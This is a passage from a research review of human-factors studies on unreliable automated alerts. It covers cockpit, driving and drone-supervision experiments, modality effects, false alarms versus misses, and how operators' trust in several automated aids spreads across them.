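Every alert in the drone flights and the gauge experiment was a sound, so these studies cannot show whether the same false alarms would have done less harm if the alert had been a light on the screen. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, compared a spoken alert with a coloured one at two false alarm rates. Their pilots did better when the alert gave more false alarms and missed less, which counts against the view that false alarms are the worse error.

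Two driving studies from 2026 are relevant to the same questions. All of these experiments gave people unreliable alerts, and the cockpit experiments and one of the driving studies also varied the alerts' modality. None varied how many systems one person watched.

### A voice or a red border

Twelve student pilots took part in each of two experiments. To simulate flying, they used a joystick with their left hand to keep a drifting cursor inside a box in the middle of the screen. A traffic display in the upper right corner showed up to four other aircraft at a time, with a new one appearing every ten seconds. About half of these aircraft were on course to come within three nautical miles, and the pilots had to click on those. The researchers told the pilots to give tracking slightly more weight than traffic, since flying the aircraft comes first.

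An automated alert warned of these conflicts. In half of the runs a red border lit up around the traffic display, and in the other half a synthetic voice said "conflict conflict". The experiments come from a doctoral dissertation, *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations* (Colcombe, 2006). At least some of the spoken alerts came with a colour change in the threatening aircraft's icon, so they were not purely auditory. In a trial run, six people looking at the tracking task responded to the colour in 489 milliseconds and to the voice in 572, so any advantage of the voice in the experiments cannot be explained by the coloured alert being hard to notice.

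The second experiment repeated the first with new pilots and a lower alert threshold. These are the figures for one 14-minute run with the simple on-off alert, followed by the pilots' average results:

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts and non-conflicts | 46 and 34 | 40 and 40 |
| Conflicts without an alert | 10 | 4 |
| False alarms | 10 | 16 |
| Alerts in total | 46 | 52 |
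| Positive predictive value | 78% | 69% |
| Share of silences that were safe | 71% | 86% |
| d' of the alert alone | 1.33 | 1.54 |
| d' of pilots using the alert | 1.89 | 3.38 |
| Tracking error | 273.7 | 244.7 |

(The counts for Experiment 2 follow the paper's text and the dissertation, which agree with the reported d'. The paper's own table lists 58 alerts.)

The pilots in Experiment 2 were better at both jobs, which looks like a strong case for a low threshold. But the improvement in detection is too large for the alert to have produced by itself. Two independent sources of evidence can reach a combined d' of at most

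√(d'₁² + d'₂²),

so a pilot who scores 3.38 with the help of an alert whose d' is 1.54 must have a d' of at least 3.0 from reading the traffic alone. In Experiment 1 the same calculation requires only 1.3. Either the second group of pilots read the display much better, or the first group let a poor alert drag them below what they could have done by themselves. The experiments had no condition without an alert, so there is no way to tell which.

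Wickens and Colcombe admit that the jump "remains somewhat unexplained". They suggest that false alarms made the pilots answer later, when it was easier to see how close two aircraft would pass, but overall response times did not differ reliably between the experiments. Different pilots worked with each threshold, so the second dozen students may also have been better at the task, although they had about the same flying experience as the first dozen (102 hours against 97).

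The evidence on tracking is thinner than it looks too. Error was 11% lower in Experiment 2, and Wickens and Colcombe attribute this to reliance: with fewer misses to worry about, pilots could leave the traffic display alone while it was silent. They report p = 0.05, but the usual test for two groups of twelve would give about 0.09. Nor did the pilots' eyes move as that explanation would suggest. They spent 53% of the time on the tracking task and 28% on the traffic display, with no difference between the experiments. In the drone flights, by contrast, misses visibly pulled the pilots' gaze to the gauges. Colcombe supposes that the pilots in Experiment 2 gained mental capacity rather than viewing time, which may be true but is hard to check. (The dissertation's abstract says that false alarms raised tracking error. Its results show the opposite.)

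The compliance results are the most confusing. According to the paper's abstract, compliance fell as false alarms increased. With more false alarms, pilots in Experiment 2 did take about a second longer to respond when tracking was easy, and also when the alert had three levels instead of two, but compliance rose with the simple on-off alert. In Experiment 1, pilots were slower on conflicts that triggered an alert than on those the alert missed, but in Experiment 2 they were faster on the alerted ones.

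This is less strange given that the positive predictive value fell only from 78% to 69%. The pilots had little reason to stop believing the alert, and the absence of an alert had become more reliable. Response time is also a rough measure here, because it was counted from when an aircraft appeared on the display. The alert came five seconds before the aircraft's closest approach, so each response time includes some waiting for the alert.

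### Did the voice interrupt the flying?

In Experiment 1, pilots told conflicts from harmless traffic better when the alert was spoken (d' = 2.14) than when it was visual (d' = 1.37), and they tracked equally well in both cases. Multiple resource theory predicts roughly this result for people whose eyes are already busy.

With more false alarms, the pattern shifted towards auditory preemption. Pilots responded to the voice in 8.9 seconds and to the colour in 9.5, and detected conflicts almost equally well with both, but their tracking error was 5% higher with the voice. Each of these differences fell just short of statistical significance. The comparison across experiments is firmer. Tracking error fell from Experiment 1 to Experiment 2 with both kinds of alert, but significantly more with the coloured one. This suggests that the voice gained less from the lower threshold, but it does not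 show that false alarms made spoken alerts worse in absolute terms.

Wickens and Colcombe think that preemption became dominant because more alerts interrupted the pilots. By the counts above, the increase was from 46 to 52 voice alerts in 14 minutes, which is a small difference to base the explanation on. Colcombe's other explanation seems more plausible. When the alert misses many conflicts, pilots must keep checking the traffic display themselves, so a sound helps by adding less to their heavy visual workload. A sound helps less when misses are rare, because pilots then have visual attention to spare. This would also explain why the voice's advantage in detecting conflicts almost disappeared in Experiment 2.

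Spoken alerts probably did interrupt the pilots somewhat. Across both experiments, pilots looked at the traffic display more and at the tracking task less when the alert was spoken.

The dissertation has two more experiments, both with the false-alarm-prone alert, in which mental arithmetic replaced the joystick task. In the first, pilots listened to pairs of numbers for heading, altitude and airspeed, as they might over the radio. They worked out the three differences and held them in memory until a pause. This time pilots were slower with the voice alert (8.1 seconds) than with the colour alert (7.7 seconds). Detection was worse than it had been during tracking, especially with the voice alert. When a voice alert came late in a set of numbers, with memory nearly full, pilots did worse on both tasks. In the last experiment, the numbers appeared on the screen, and it made no difference whether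 the alert was spoken or shown in colour.

A spoken alert is therefore a good choice when the supervisor's other task is visual, but a doubtful one when that task involves listening. A drone supervisor talking to a ground crew by radio would be more like the pilots doing sums by ear than the pilots using the joystick.

### Why a third alert level did not help

False alarms might do less harm if the alert also showed how sure the system was. The pilots had such an alert in half of their runs. Clear conflicts still triggered the red border or the words "conflict conflict", while borderline cases triggered an amber border or the words "traffic traffic". Colcombe expected pilots to wait until they had the cursor under control before responding to amber alerts, and so to track better.

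Pilots did delay dealing with amber alerts. In Experiment 1 they took 10.2 seconds over conflicts with an amber alert and 7.5 seconds over those with a red one, and in Experiment 2 the times were 13.2 and 9.6 seconds. However, their tracking was no better during amber alerts than during the same encounters with the on-off alert. In Experiment 1 tracking error was 7% higher with the three-level alert than with the on-off alert, mainly because of the visual version. In both arithmetic experiments the three-level alert slowed responses by more than a second.

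Wickens and Colcombe conclude that the value of such alerts is unclear, and Colcombe wonders whether the pilots' decisions were too simple to benefit. A more basic problem, judging by the counts, is that an amber alert gave the pilots no help in deciding whether to click. Amber covered aircraft that would pass at three miles, which counted as conflicts, and at four miles, which did not. Real conflicts made up 10 of the 21 amber alerts in Experiment 1 and 10 of the 20 in Experiment 2, about the same proportion as among all the aircraft.

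Moving those cases to amber also made red alerts only slightly more accurate. They were correct 81% of the time in Experiment 1 and 71% in Experiment 2, compared with 78% and 69% for the on-off alert. The absence of an alert was no more reliable than it had been with the on-off system. Pilots had an extra signal to interpret and learned from it only that the case was close. These results are a good reason to avoid this division of the scale, but they are weak evidence about graded alerts in general.

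Other results favor graded alerts. Wickens and Colcombe cite a 1988 experiment by Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz in which people handled the alerted task better with graded alerts when the tracking task was hard. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, describe a driving simulator study in which drivers made fewer inappropriate responses with graded collision warnings than with single-stage ones, and trusted the graded warnings more.

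### Are misses or false alarms worse?

Wickens and Colcombe conclude that designers are justified in accepting four false alarms for each miss. Dixon and colleagues, working in the same laboratory, had found that false alarms were more harmful overall than misses. Both studies paired a joystick task with a visual monitoring task. About half of the events were real in both, so a difference in base rates can't explain the disagreement.

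The size of the increase in false alarms probably explains most of the difference between the gauge and cockpit results, since a moderate increase can be harmless or even useful, while an extreme one can be very harmful. In the gauge experiment, the false-alarm-prone alarm sounded nine times as often as the miss-prone one. The cockpit experiments only replaced six misses with six false alarms. Their "miss-prone" alert made both errors equally often, so they compared a neutral alert with one somewhat prone to false alarms. The latter gave a false alarm for 40% of harmless aircraft, while the gauge alarm did so on 80% of trials without a failure.

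Checking an alert was also harder in the gauge experiment, so each false alarm disrupted tracking more. The traffic display began six degrees of visual angle from the cursor, and a ring around the pilot's own aircraft marked the three-mile limit. The gauge was about twice as far from the joystick task as the traffic display and much harder to read.

The cry-wolf delay also had different consequences in different experiments. Two aircraft on converging paths become easier to judge as they approach, so a pilot who puts off responding to a doubtful alert may give a better answer. In the drone flights, waiting did not make an out-of-range gauge any clearer, and if a pilot took more than 30 seconds to report the fault, it counted as undetected.

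Instructions may have contributed, since people can more easily delay responding to an alert when they have been told to put another task first. The cockpit pilots were told to favour tracking, while Dixon and colleagues told their students to treat the two tasks as equal and paid bonuses for performance.

Base rates matter when applying this result outside the laboratory. When conflicts and harmless aircraft are equally common, moving from the first threshold to the second adds about one false alarm for each extra conflict that gets an alert. With the same two settings in the four-drone example, the lower threshold alerts on 18 of the 20 events instead of about 16, but false alarms rise from 288 to 392. That is about 44 more false alarms for each extra event, and the positive predictive value is 4%. Wickens and Colcombe also warn that alerts for very rare events may be right far less often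 than theirs, which was right about 70% of the time. Their result supports tolerating some false alarms to avoid misses, but it can't support a four-to-one ratio for a drone fleet, which would require a much better detector than theirs.

### Drivers who heard beeps

Song and Wolfe showed young drivers in Toronto one- to five-second clips from real dashboard cameras. In their first experiment, every clip contained a hazard that called for immediate action, and the driver pressed a key to indicate whether it was on the left or the right. (The paper gives 46 participants, though its statistics fit 48.) One block of 100 clips had no warnings. In the other, three quick beeps sounded in 80% of the clips, at one of four moments from half a second before the hazard began to a tenth of a second after. The remaining 20% were misses, in which a hazard appeared but no warning sounded.

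The beeps helped drivers at all four timings. Drivers located the hazard 77 milliseconds after it began when the beep came half a second early, and 289 milliseconds after it began when the two came together. Song and Wolfe estimate that early warnings made drivers about 400 milliseconds faster than no warning. Accuracy stayed above 90%, though the earliest beep lowered it by about three percentage points. When the system missed a hazard, drivers were no slower than in the block without warnings, so there was no sign that they had begun to wait for the beep.

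But a beep in this experiment could never be false. It meant that a hazard was present or about to appear, so the driver only had to pick a side.

The second experiment, with 48 new drivers, added false alarms. Half of the clips now had no hazard, and the driver first had to decide whether there was one. A beep sounded in half of the clips. For one group it was right 80% of the time, with 80 correct beeps, 20 misses and 20 false alarms. For the other group it was right 50% of the time, so it carried no information.

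Drivers in neither group found hazards faster or more accurately with a beep than without one, and the better beep helped no more than the useless one. A Bayesian analysis, which compares the evidence for no effect with the evidence for an effect, favoured no effect by about 19 to 1 for accuracy and 12 to 1 for speed.

Song and Wolfe conclude that drivers ignored the warnings. But the warnings still had some effect, because after a clip without a hazard, drivers answered "no hazard" faster if the clip had contained a false beep. The sound seems to have kept them alert without helping them find hazards.

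It is puzzling that drivers ignored the 80% beep when pilots used a worse alert. The beep's d' was about 1.7, against 1.33 and 1.54 for the two cockpit alerts, and 80% of its warnings were true. Song and Wolfe suggest that people may tolerate only a certain number of false alarms in a session. Earlier simulator studies in which warnings still helped had eight or fewer, while theirs had at least 20. The cockpit experiments don't fit that explanation. A pilot in Experiment 2 met about 64 false alarms in a session with the on-off alert, and still responded faster to conflicts with an alert than to those without one.

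A better explanation is that the drivers didn't need the help. They had one task, they were looking straight at the road, and they located about 93% of hazards correctly. Meyer and Kuchar's calculations showed that a weak aid adds almost nothing to a strong observer, so ignoring the warnings was close to the best policy. The pilots, however, also had to control a cursor and could not watch the traffic all the time. Song and Wolfe say that warnings might help drivers more when they are distracted or the hazards are harder to see.

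Comparing the two experiments doesn't isolate the effect of false alarms, because the share of clips with a hazard also fell from 100% to 50% and the question changed from "which side?" to "is there one?" Average response time with a correct beep rose from about 0.3 to 1.7 seconds, which shows how different the two tasks were. The experiments used only sound warnings, so they can't show whether a visual warning would have lost its value in the same way.

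### One false warning about an ambulance

The driving study that compares modalities, *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (Weibull, Norell and colleagues, 2026), tested a warning that asks drivers to make way for an emergency vehicle. The warning is based on the vehicle's most probable route, so it is false whenever the vehicle leaves that route. In a simulator, 80 Swedish drivers, with an average age of 53, drove on a three-lane motorway for about half an hour. Half heard a voice asking them to make way, and the other half saw the same message in white and blue on the instrument panel. The warning started 18 seconds before the emergency vehicle was due to pass.

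Each driver received three warnings, about eight minutes apart, one of them false. For half of the drivers the order was true, false, true, and for the others it was false, true, true. The measure was how many seconds the driver held up the emergency vehicle.

| | Delay to the emergency vehicle |
|---|---|
| Spoken warning | 3.4 s |
| Visual warning | 5.4 s |
| First real vehicle, no earlier false warning | 1.6 s |
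| First real vehicle, after a false warning | 8.5 s |
| Second real vehicle, order true-false-true | 3.6 s |
| Second real vehicle, order false-true-true | 4.0 s |

A single false warning at the start made drivers almost seven seconds slower to move over. But after one true warning, they moved over about as quickly as the other drivers, who by then had also received one true and one false warning. Weibull and colleagues infer that the proportion of false warnings matters more than their order.

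Boredom can't explain the result, because the drivers who began with a false warning did better 27 minutes into the drive than at 19 minutes. Some drivers did complain of boredom after 20 minutes, and the two groups met their first real vehicle at different times, 11 and 19 minutes in.

People responded to the spoken warning two seconds faster than to the visual one. An earlier study that Weibull and colleagues describe found no such difference, but its spoken warning and dashboard sign carried different messages. In the newer study, the two warnings had identical wording, and the researchers had used trial runs to match them for urgency, credibility and clarity.

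The study found no sign that a false warning did more harm in one modality than in the other (p = 0.37 for the combination of modality and order). The analysis seems to have covered 72 drivers, or about 18 in each of the four groups, so it could have missed a moderate difference. More importantly, the study did not measure how well people drove while the voice was speaking, so it could not test for auditory preemption. The cockpit experiments did include such a measure, and the only evidence here that false alarms may do more harm when warnings are auditory is a modest difference they found between two groups of twelve students.

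### What carries over to several vehicles

The traffic display resembles a small fleet because one alert covers up to four moving aircraft. The pilots heard or saw an alert about every 15 seconds. A supervisor of four drones would get alerts at the same rate if each drone gave one a minute, and a supervisor of 12 would get one every five seconds. Adding drones with the same detector and base rate does not change the positive predictive value, but it multiplies the interruptions, so a voice alert that is tolerable for one drone may not be for a dozen.

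The emergency-vehicle result is more worrying for fleets than for cars. With the drone assistant from the first section, a new supervisor's first alert would be false about 84% of the time. Most supervisors would therefore start out like the drivers who held up the ambulance for eight seconds, and they would usually get several more false alerts before a true one could restore their confidence. A larger fleet produces true alerts sooner, which might help if supervisors judge the alert system as a whole, but if they judge each drone separately, they would have to build trust in each new one.

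An alert for several vehicles must also identify which one is in trouble, so it can name the wrong one. The beeps in Toronto indicated only when to look. Song and Wolfe contrast them with an earlier experiment in which a visual cue marked a place on the road and was right half of the time. Drivers found the hazard faster when the cue was right, but their accuracy dropped drastically when it marked the wrong place. A supervisor who hears "drone 3" when drone 1 is failing may be worse off than one who hears only a beep and must check the whole grid.

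## Watching several displays whose automation differs in reliability

A supervisor of several drones could judge the alert system as a whole or judge each drone's alerts separately. To find out which people do, researchers give one person several automated displays that differ in reliability. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people monitor three displays in a simulated control station for unmanned aircraft. The automation was 70% reliable on one display, 85% on another and 95% on the third.

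This experiment and the others below varied the automation's reliability. The number of displays differed only between studies, and none of them compared visual with auditory alerts.

The automation could fail by not reporting something that was there (an automation miss) or by reporting something that wasn't (an automation false alarm). Participants had to notice both kinds of failure, once under low and once under high workload.

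Participants failed to notice the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and they did worse overall when the workload was high. A display's reliability made little difference to how well they caught its failures. They divided their gaze roughly equally among the three displays throughout the session.

Supervisors who pay equal attention to displays of unequal reliability will miss more events on the less reliable ones. Suppose reliability means the share of events the automation reports, and each display has 100 events. The three displays then leave 30, 15 and 5 events unreported. A supervisor who catches the same share of these on each display will miss six times as many on the least reliable display as on the most reliable.

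Spending more time on the displays whose automation misses more events would help, though less than one might expect. If the chance of catching an unreported event equals the share of time the supervisor spends looking at its display, dividing that time equally catches about 17 of the 50 events. Dividing it 60%, 30% and 10%, in proportion to the misses, catches 23. Watching only the display with the most misses would catch 30, but the supervisor would catch none of the misses on the other two.

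### Why a miss is harder to catch

A false alarm shows the supervisor where and when to look, but a miss gives no such clue. In the four-drone example from the first section, the assistant gives 116 alerts, and if each one names a value, the supervisor can check them all with 116 readings. The two events that the assistant misses are somewhere in 884 silent windows with 24 values each, or about 21,000 readings. McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2013), in *Understanding human management of automation errors*, divide dealing with such errors into detecting, understanding and correcting them. With a false alarm, the supervisor is already looking at the right place when detection begins.

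The ratio of 2.5 may exaggerate the difference in difficulty, because it is based only on the automation's failures. A person who rejected every report would catch every false alarm but also wrongly reject every correct report. Some of the advantage for false alarms could therefore come from a general readiness to disagree with the automation.

The pattern did appear again when failures were very rare. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2021) asked 73 people to monitor three search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made one miss and one false alarm and was otherwise right. Only 34% of people caught the miss, while 67% caught the false alarm. Each percentage depends on a single event, and a more conspicuous target might have changed it considerably. But automation that misses once in 40 minutes is closer to what a supervisor would meet in real use than automation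 that fails three times in ten.

Trust in the automation fell among participants who noticed a failure and rose among those who didn't, even though the second group most needed to check the automation more closely.

This makes it hard to learn which display is less reliable. Suppose an 85% reliable display and a 95% reliable one each have 20 events. Supervisors who notice every error will see more errors on the less reliable display about 79% of the time. If they notice only a third of the errors, that drops to about 53%. They would then have little reason to prefer one display to the other, so people who look at both equally may simply be unable to tell them apart.

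People can estimate reliability fairly well when they have only one alarm to judge. In the engine-gauge experiment by Onnasch and colleagues, students rated their alarm after 20 minutes and 32 failures. The groups whose alarms caught 69%, 75%, 88% and 94% of failures gave average ratings of 67%, 72%, 80% and 87%. They ranked the alarms correctly but rated the two better ones somewhat too low, although they had not been told the true figures and got no feedback on failures they had overlooked. So unnoticed misses do not always make people overrate an alarm, and people may have difficulty with three displays because they must keep track of each alarm's record separately.

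### System-wide and component-specific trust

Researchers describe two ways people trust several automated aids. With component-specific trust, a person's trust in each aid depends only on how that aid has performed. With system-wide trust, one aid's errors also change the person's trust in the others, usually lowering it. Researchers call this drop in trust the pull-down effect.

A simple way to picture the two is as a weighted average:

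expected reliability of one aid = w × its own record + (1 − w) × the average record of all the aids.

At w = 1, trust is component-specific. At w = 0, a supervisor expects the same reliability from every aid, about 83% for the three displays above, which overestimates the worst display and underestimates the best. Most people are presumably in between. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, count any contamination between aids as system-wide trust. Their definition puts a person with w = 0.9 in the same category as a person with w = 0, although the first would treat the three displays very differently from one another.

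Early evidence suggested that people trust each component of a system separately. Lopez and colleagues describe experiments from the 1990s in which Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems. One subsystem sometimes failed, and people's trust in it changed without affecting their trust in the other two.

Later experiments with gauges suggested the opposite. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people monitor two gauges during a tracking task that simulated flying a drone. Each gauge had its own aid, and the aids differed in reliability. The participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one overall estimate of reliability.

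With two aids, though, one bad aid is half of the system. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) reviews the experiments that followed. In one with four gauges, three aids were reliable and one was not, and participants had no competing task. In another with eight gauges, seven aids were perfect and the eighth was either perfect or 70% reliable. Pull-down appeared in both. A 70% aid among perfect ones lowers the system's weighted average reliability by 15 points with two aids, 7.5 with four and less than 4 with eight, so it is somewhat surprising that the effect was still visible with eight.

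In the eight-gauge experiment, false alarms spread distrust more than misses did. Misses may damage trust less because people overlook them. The near-perfect automation study is consistent with this explanation, but the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues gave it little support.

Rice and colleagues also ran two online surveys, one asking 94 Americans to imagine a flight and the other asking 120 to imagine a trip in a rental car. Some respondents read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake or that the low-fuel light was faulty, while the rest read the same story without the failure. Those who read about a single failure trusted unrelated equipment on the aircraft or car less. Of all the personal characteristics in the survey, only negative feelings about failing devices predicted how far trust fell, and they explained at most about a fifth of the variation. But respondents knew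 nothing about how the other devices had performed, so they could reasonably have taken the failure as a sign of poor maintenance.

System-wide trust is also reasonable for some supervisors. If four drones run the same detection software, an error by one is evidence about the other three, so the supervisor should pool their records. Even with different software, it makes sense to judge each drone partly by the group average until it has a long enough record of its own. System-wide trust becomes a mistake when the aids are independent and the supervisor has had time to see that they are. Most of the experiments made the aids independent but gave people less than an hour with them. Lopez and colleagues point out that only three studies ran over several days, two of them by Lee and Moray, and that these are among the few to find component-specific trust.

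Foroughi and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that people start with system-wide trust. People looked at the displays equally, which fits this view because researchers usually take more looking at an automated display as a sign of less trust in it, as the review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021) explains. But people who had never learned that the displays differed in reliability would also look at them equally. Showing that distrust spread from the worst display to the best would require a comparison group whose displays were all reliable.

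### Telling people which drone to doubt

In *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, Shaw (2022) had 161 students supervise four simulated drones that flew to their targets without help. At each target, the automation labelled the vehicle in a photograph as an enemy or a friend. The student could look at the photograph for up to 2.5 seconds before deciding, or accept the label without looking. For some students, all four drones were always right. For the others, one drone was right 70% of the time and the other three were always right.

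Half of the students had no information about the drones' accuracy. When one drone was unreliable, they trusted all four about equally and checked the drones' photographs about equally often. The other half knew each drone's accuracy in advance and got feedback after every response. Their trust ratings followed the drones' true accuracy much more closely, but their performance improved only slightly. Shaw concludes that even perfect knowledge of accuracy may not remove the effect.

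Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, appear to describe the same experiment, so the two publications should not count as independent support. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, found something similar with four gauges and aids that were 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback improved overall performance, but people still showed largely system-wide trust in how often they agreed with each aid.

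Making the drones look different doesn't seem to help people judge each one separately either. In a 2018 experiment by Kluck and colleagues, which Lopez and colleagues describe, half of the participants supervised four similar drones and half supervised four that differed in colour, wing shape and size. Both groups let one drone's errors affect their trust in the others. Lopez and colleagues suggest that people noticed the differences but still thought of each one as just another drone.

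In an experiment with voice assistants, 82 students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or by asking an assistant. Half of them had one assistant for the whole house, and the others had four, each with its own name and voice. Every room worked perfectly for the first 12 trials, but the living room's lights failed 40% of the time over the next 48.

Trust in the living room fell by more than 20 points on a 100-point scale in both groups. Trust in the other rooms rose from about 46 to 65 with one voice, but barely changed with four, going from about 45 to 42. Lopez and colleagues interpret the one-voice result as system-wide trust, because the living room's failures coincided with a change in trust elsewhere, and the four-voice result as component-specific trust.

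That reading fits their definition, but a rise is the opposite of pull-down. The automation in the other three rooms had never failed, so students who heard one voice rated it more accurately than students who heard four, who still gave it only 42. The four voices helped people judge the rooms separately but did not make their trust more accurate. The number of voices also did not reliably affect how often students used the automation. The task was easy, with no time pressure, and the assistant announced its own failures, whereas a supervisor watching for misses gets no such announcement.

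Lopez and colleagues suggest why unreliable aids lowered trust in reliable ones more strongly in other experiments. People under time pressure or with a second task may have to depend on either the whole system or none of it. If so, system-wide trust should be most common among busy supervisors, who have the least time for unnecessary checks on a reliable drone.

### What a poor alarm costs the other tasks

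Extra checking takes attention from other tasks, and Onnasch and colleagues measured both the checking and performance on those tasks. The students in their study watched four engine gauges while using a joystick to keep a cursor centred and pumping fuel between tanks. They were told to give the three tasks equal priority. Sixteen gauge failures occurred in each of three ten-minute blocks. Each failure lasted until the student reset the gauge, or for ten seconds if the student did not notice it. The alarm, a red light above the gauges, showed that a gauge had failed but not which one.

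*Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, a 2012 conference paper by Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey on the same experiment, reports how often the students caught failures that the alarm missed. With 13 students in each group, the percentages correspond to the counts in brackets.

| Failures that set off the alarm | Failures detected by alarm and student together | Alarm's misses that students caught | Tracking error, first block | Tracking error, last block |
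|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 73.2% | | 131.8 | 124.6 |
| 68.75% | 90.7% | 74.9% (146 of 195) | 117.6 | 126.9 |
| 75% | 92.5% | 70.5% (110 of 156) | 136.1 | 126.8 |
| 87.5% | 93.3% | 57.7% (45 of 78) | 144.6 | 127.6 |
| 93.75% | 95.8% | 51.3% (20 of 39) | 137.8 | 129.6 |

Judged only by gauge detection, even the worst alarm seems worth having. It raised detection by more than 17 points, about three quarters of the best alarm's gain, and the differences among the four alarms were not statistically reliable.

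Students with the worst alarm, however, spent as much of their time looking at the gauges as students with no alarm, and in both groups that time grew from block to block. When the alarm missed a failure, they caught it about as often as the unaided students caught failures overall. In effect, they did all the monitoring themselves and had the alarm's detections as well. That is good for safety, but the alarm didn't free them to look elsewhere, which is also part of its purpose. Students with the two best alarms looked at the gauges less and at the cursor more.

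The harm to tracking is less certain. Only the students with the worst alarm got worse at tracking during the session, and Onnasch and colleagues attribute this to the students shifting their attention to the gauges. But these students started out better than the other groups and finished level with them. Students without an alarm also looked at the gauges more over time, and their tracking improved. The explanation may be partly right, since the group with the worst alarm moved the most gaze away from the cursor, but an unusually good first block would produce much the same numbers. The groups did not differ on the fuel task.

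The students' workload ratings didn't reflect the extra effort either, and on average they fell over the half hour. Onnasch and colleagues suspect that people couldn't keep up such a demanding routine for longer, which is plausible, but the study didn't test it. The drone flights are a clearer example of harm to another task, the search for camouflaged targets, though that effect was statistically marginal.

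Measuring only the share of the alarm's misses that students caught would mislead in the opposite direction, by suggesting that a good alarm made them careless. Students with the best alarm caught 51% of its misses, but that figure comes from only 39 events, three per student, and the decline across the groups was not statistically significant. Even if the decline was real, students and alarm together still missed fewer failures in this group than in any other.

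When one person supervises several drones, an alarm on one drone doesn't help with monitoring the others. If the alarm on drone 1 misses a third of its failures, the supervisor may watch drone 1 as closely as if it had no alarm, leaving less time for drones 2, 3 and 4. If the supervisor judges all the alarms as one system, they will also double-check the reliable alarms on those drones. An evaluation that counted only the failures on drone 1 would still show a large improvement in detecting them.

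## Novice supervisors of several robots, with and without alerts

In *Show Me What's Wrong*, Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024) tested always-correct alerts on novices who watched three or six robots at a time. Such alerts make double-checking unnecessary, so they show roughly the most that alerts could do for a person watching several machines.

Their experiment varied the number of robots and whether the robots had early warnings. Some of the other work below varied how reliable the alarms were or how strongly they directed the supervisor's attention. None of it compared visual with auditory alerts.

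### Robots that stray from their paths

Twenty-two people, mostly students, watched simulated robots move back and forth across a map along planned paths, as a drone surveying a field would. Every five seconds, a randomly chosen robot veered off its path. If nobody intervened within six seconds, the robot either returned to its path on its own or stopped. Participants could correct a robot by selecting it in a list beside the map and clicking on a point on its path. Each robot earned ten points a second while on its path, five while off it, and none once it had stopped.

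Each participant spent two and a half minutes in each of four conditions: three or six robots, with or without warnings. When a robot strayed, the warning was an orange icon beside its name in the list. Without warnings, participants had to spot the deviation on the map. A red triangle apparently marked stopped robots in every condition, so the experiment compared having an early warning with not having one. Robots strayed at the same overall rate in all conditions, so participants supervising six robots had more places to look but no more repairs to make.

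One participant preferred to watch and never intervened. For the other 21, these were the differences in the time it took to correct a stray robot:

| Comparison | Difference in correction time |
|---|---|
| Adding warnings, three robots | 1.0 s faster |
| Adding warnings, six robots | 2.1 s faster |
| Three to six robots, with warnings | 0.2 s slower (not significant) |
| Three to six robots, without warnings | 1.2 s slower |

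Warnings saved about twice as much time with six robots as with three, and participants who had them hardly slowed down when the number of robots doubled. The true benefit is probably larger, because robots that nobody corrected within six seconds presumably had no correction time to count, and most of these cases occurred with six robots and no warnings. In that condition, the median participant let 18% of the stray robots return by themselves and had two robots stop. With warnings, both medians were zero.

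The gain in points was much less impressive. Warnings added an average of 172 points out of a possible 9,000 with six robots, and produced no significant gain with three. The scoring was lenient, since a stray robot still earned half its points, whereas a drone drifting towards a power line would deserve a harsher penalty.

Participants found the task more demanding when there were more robots and when there were no warnings. They rated the robots as more capable when there were six, perhaps because each one then strayed half as often. Some participants became wary of particular robots that had strayed more than once, and one wanted to switch such a robot off. This looks like the component-specific trust that people in other experiments often failed to develop, but here it was a mistake, because the computer chose at random which robots strayed.

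### Watching the list instead of the map

More than half of the participants said that when they had warnings, they used the map mainly to steer robots back. One first watched the robots but soon found it "much easier to just watch for the warning signs". Bahodi and colleagues worry that people who work this way lose track of the overall situation, and recommend interfaces that encourage them to keep scanning everything.

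It is hard to tell whether this loss of overview did any harm. The evidence for the loss comes from interviews, because the experiment didn't measure eye movements or how well people understood what the robots were doing. Every correction also began in the list, so the list was a natural place to look. Since the warnings covered every deviation, participants had little to gain from watching the map, and ignoring it was probably the best strategy.

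For the same reason, the experiment can't show how much people would rely on alerts that sometimes fail. Participants faced deviations without a warning only in conditions where the instructions had told them to watch the map, so their performance there shows how well people monitor without help. Measuring reliance requires an alert system that people expect to warn them but that misses a critical event, and the warnings in this experiment never missed one.

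The results allow a rough estimate of how many deviations such alerts could miss and still help. Robots strayed about 30 times in each two-and-a-half-minute run. With six robots and no warnings, participants left roughly a quarter of these deviations uncorrected for six seconds, counting both robots that recovered and robots that stopped. A participant who acted on every warning in time but never looked at the map would therefore do worse than someone without warnings only if the system missed more than about a quarter of the deviations.

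With three robots, the typical participant without warnings let none return by themselves, and had about one fewer stop on average than with six, so the break-even point is only a few percent. Alerts that miss 10% of events could therefore help a supervisor of six robots who relies on them fully, but harm an equally reliant supervisor of three, who could have done better by watching the map. These figures combine medians and averages and leave out false alarms, so they are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

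Studies with accurate alerts can measure how much time supervisors save by not having to search, and how that saving grows with the number of robots, but not what happens to events that get no alert or whether people would still respond so quickly after a run of false alarms.

### When one robot takes attention from the rest

An alert about one robot draws the supervisor's attention away from the others. One participant in Bahodi and colleagues' study dealt with each warning immediately, then returned to the list and found that another robot had gone off track.

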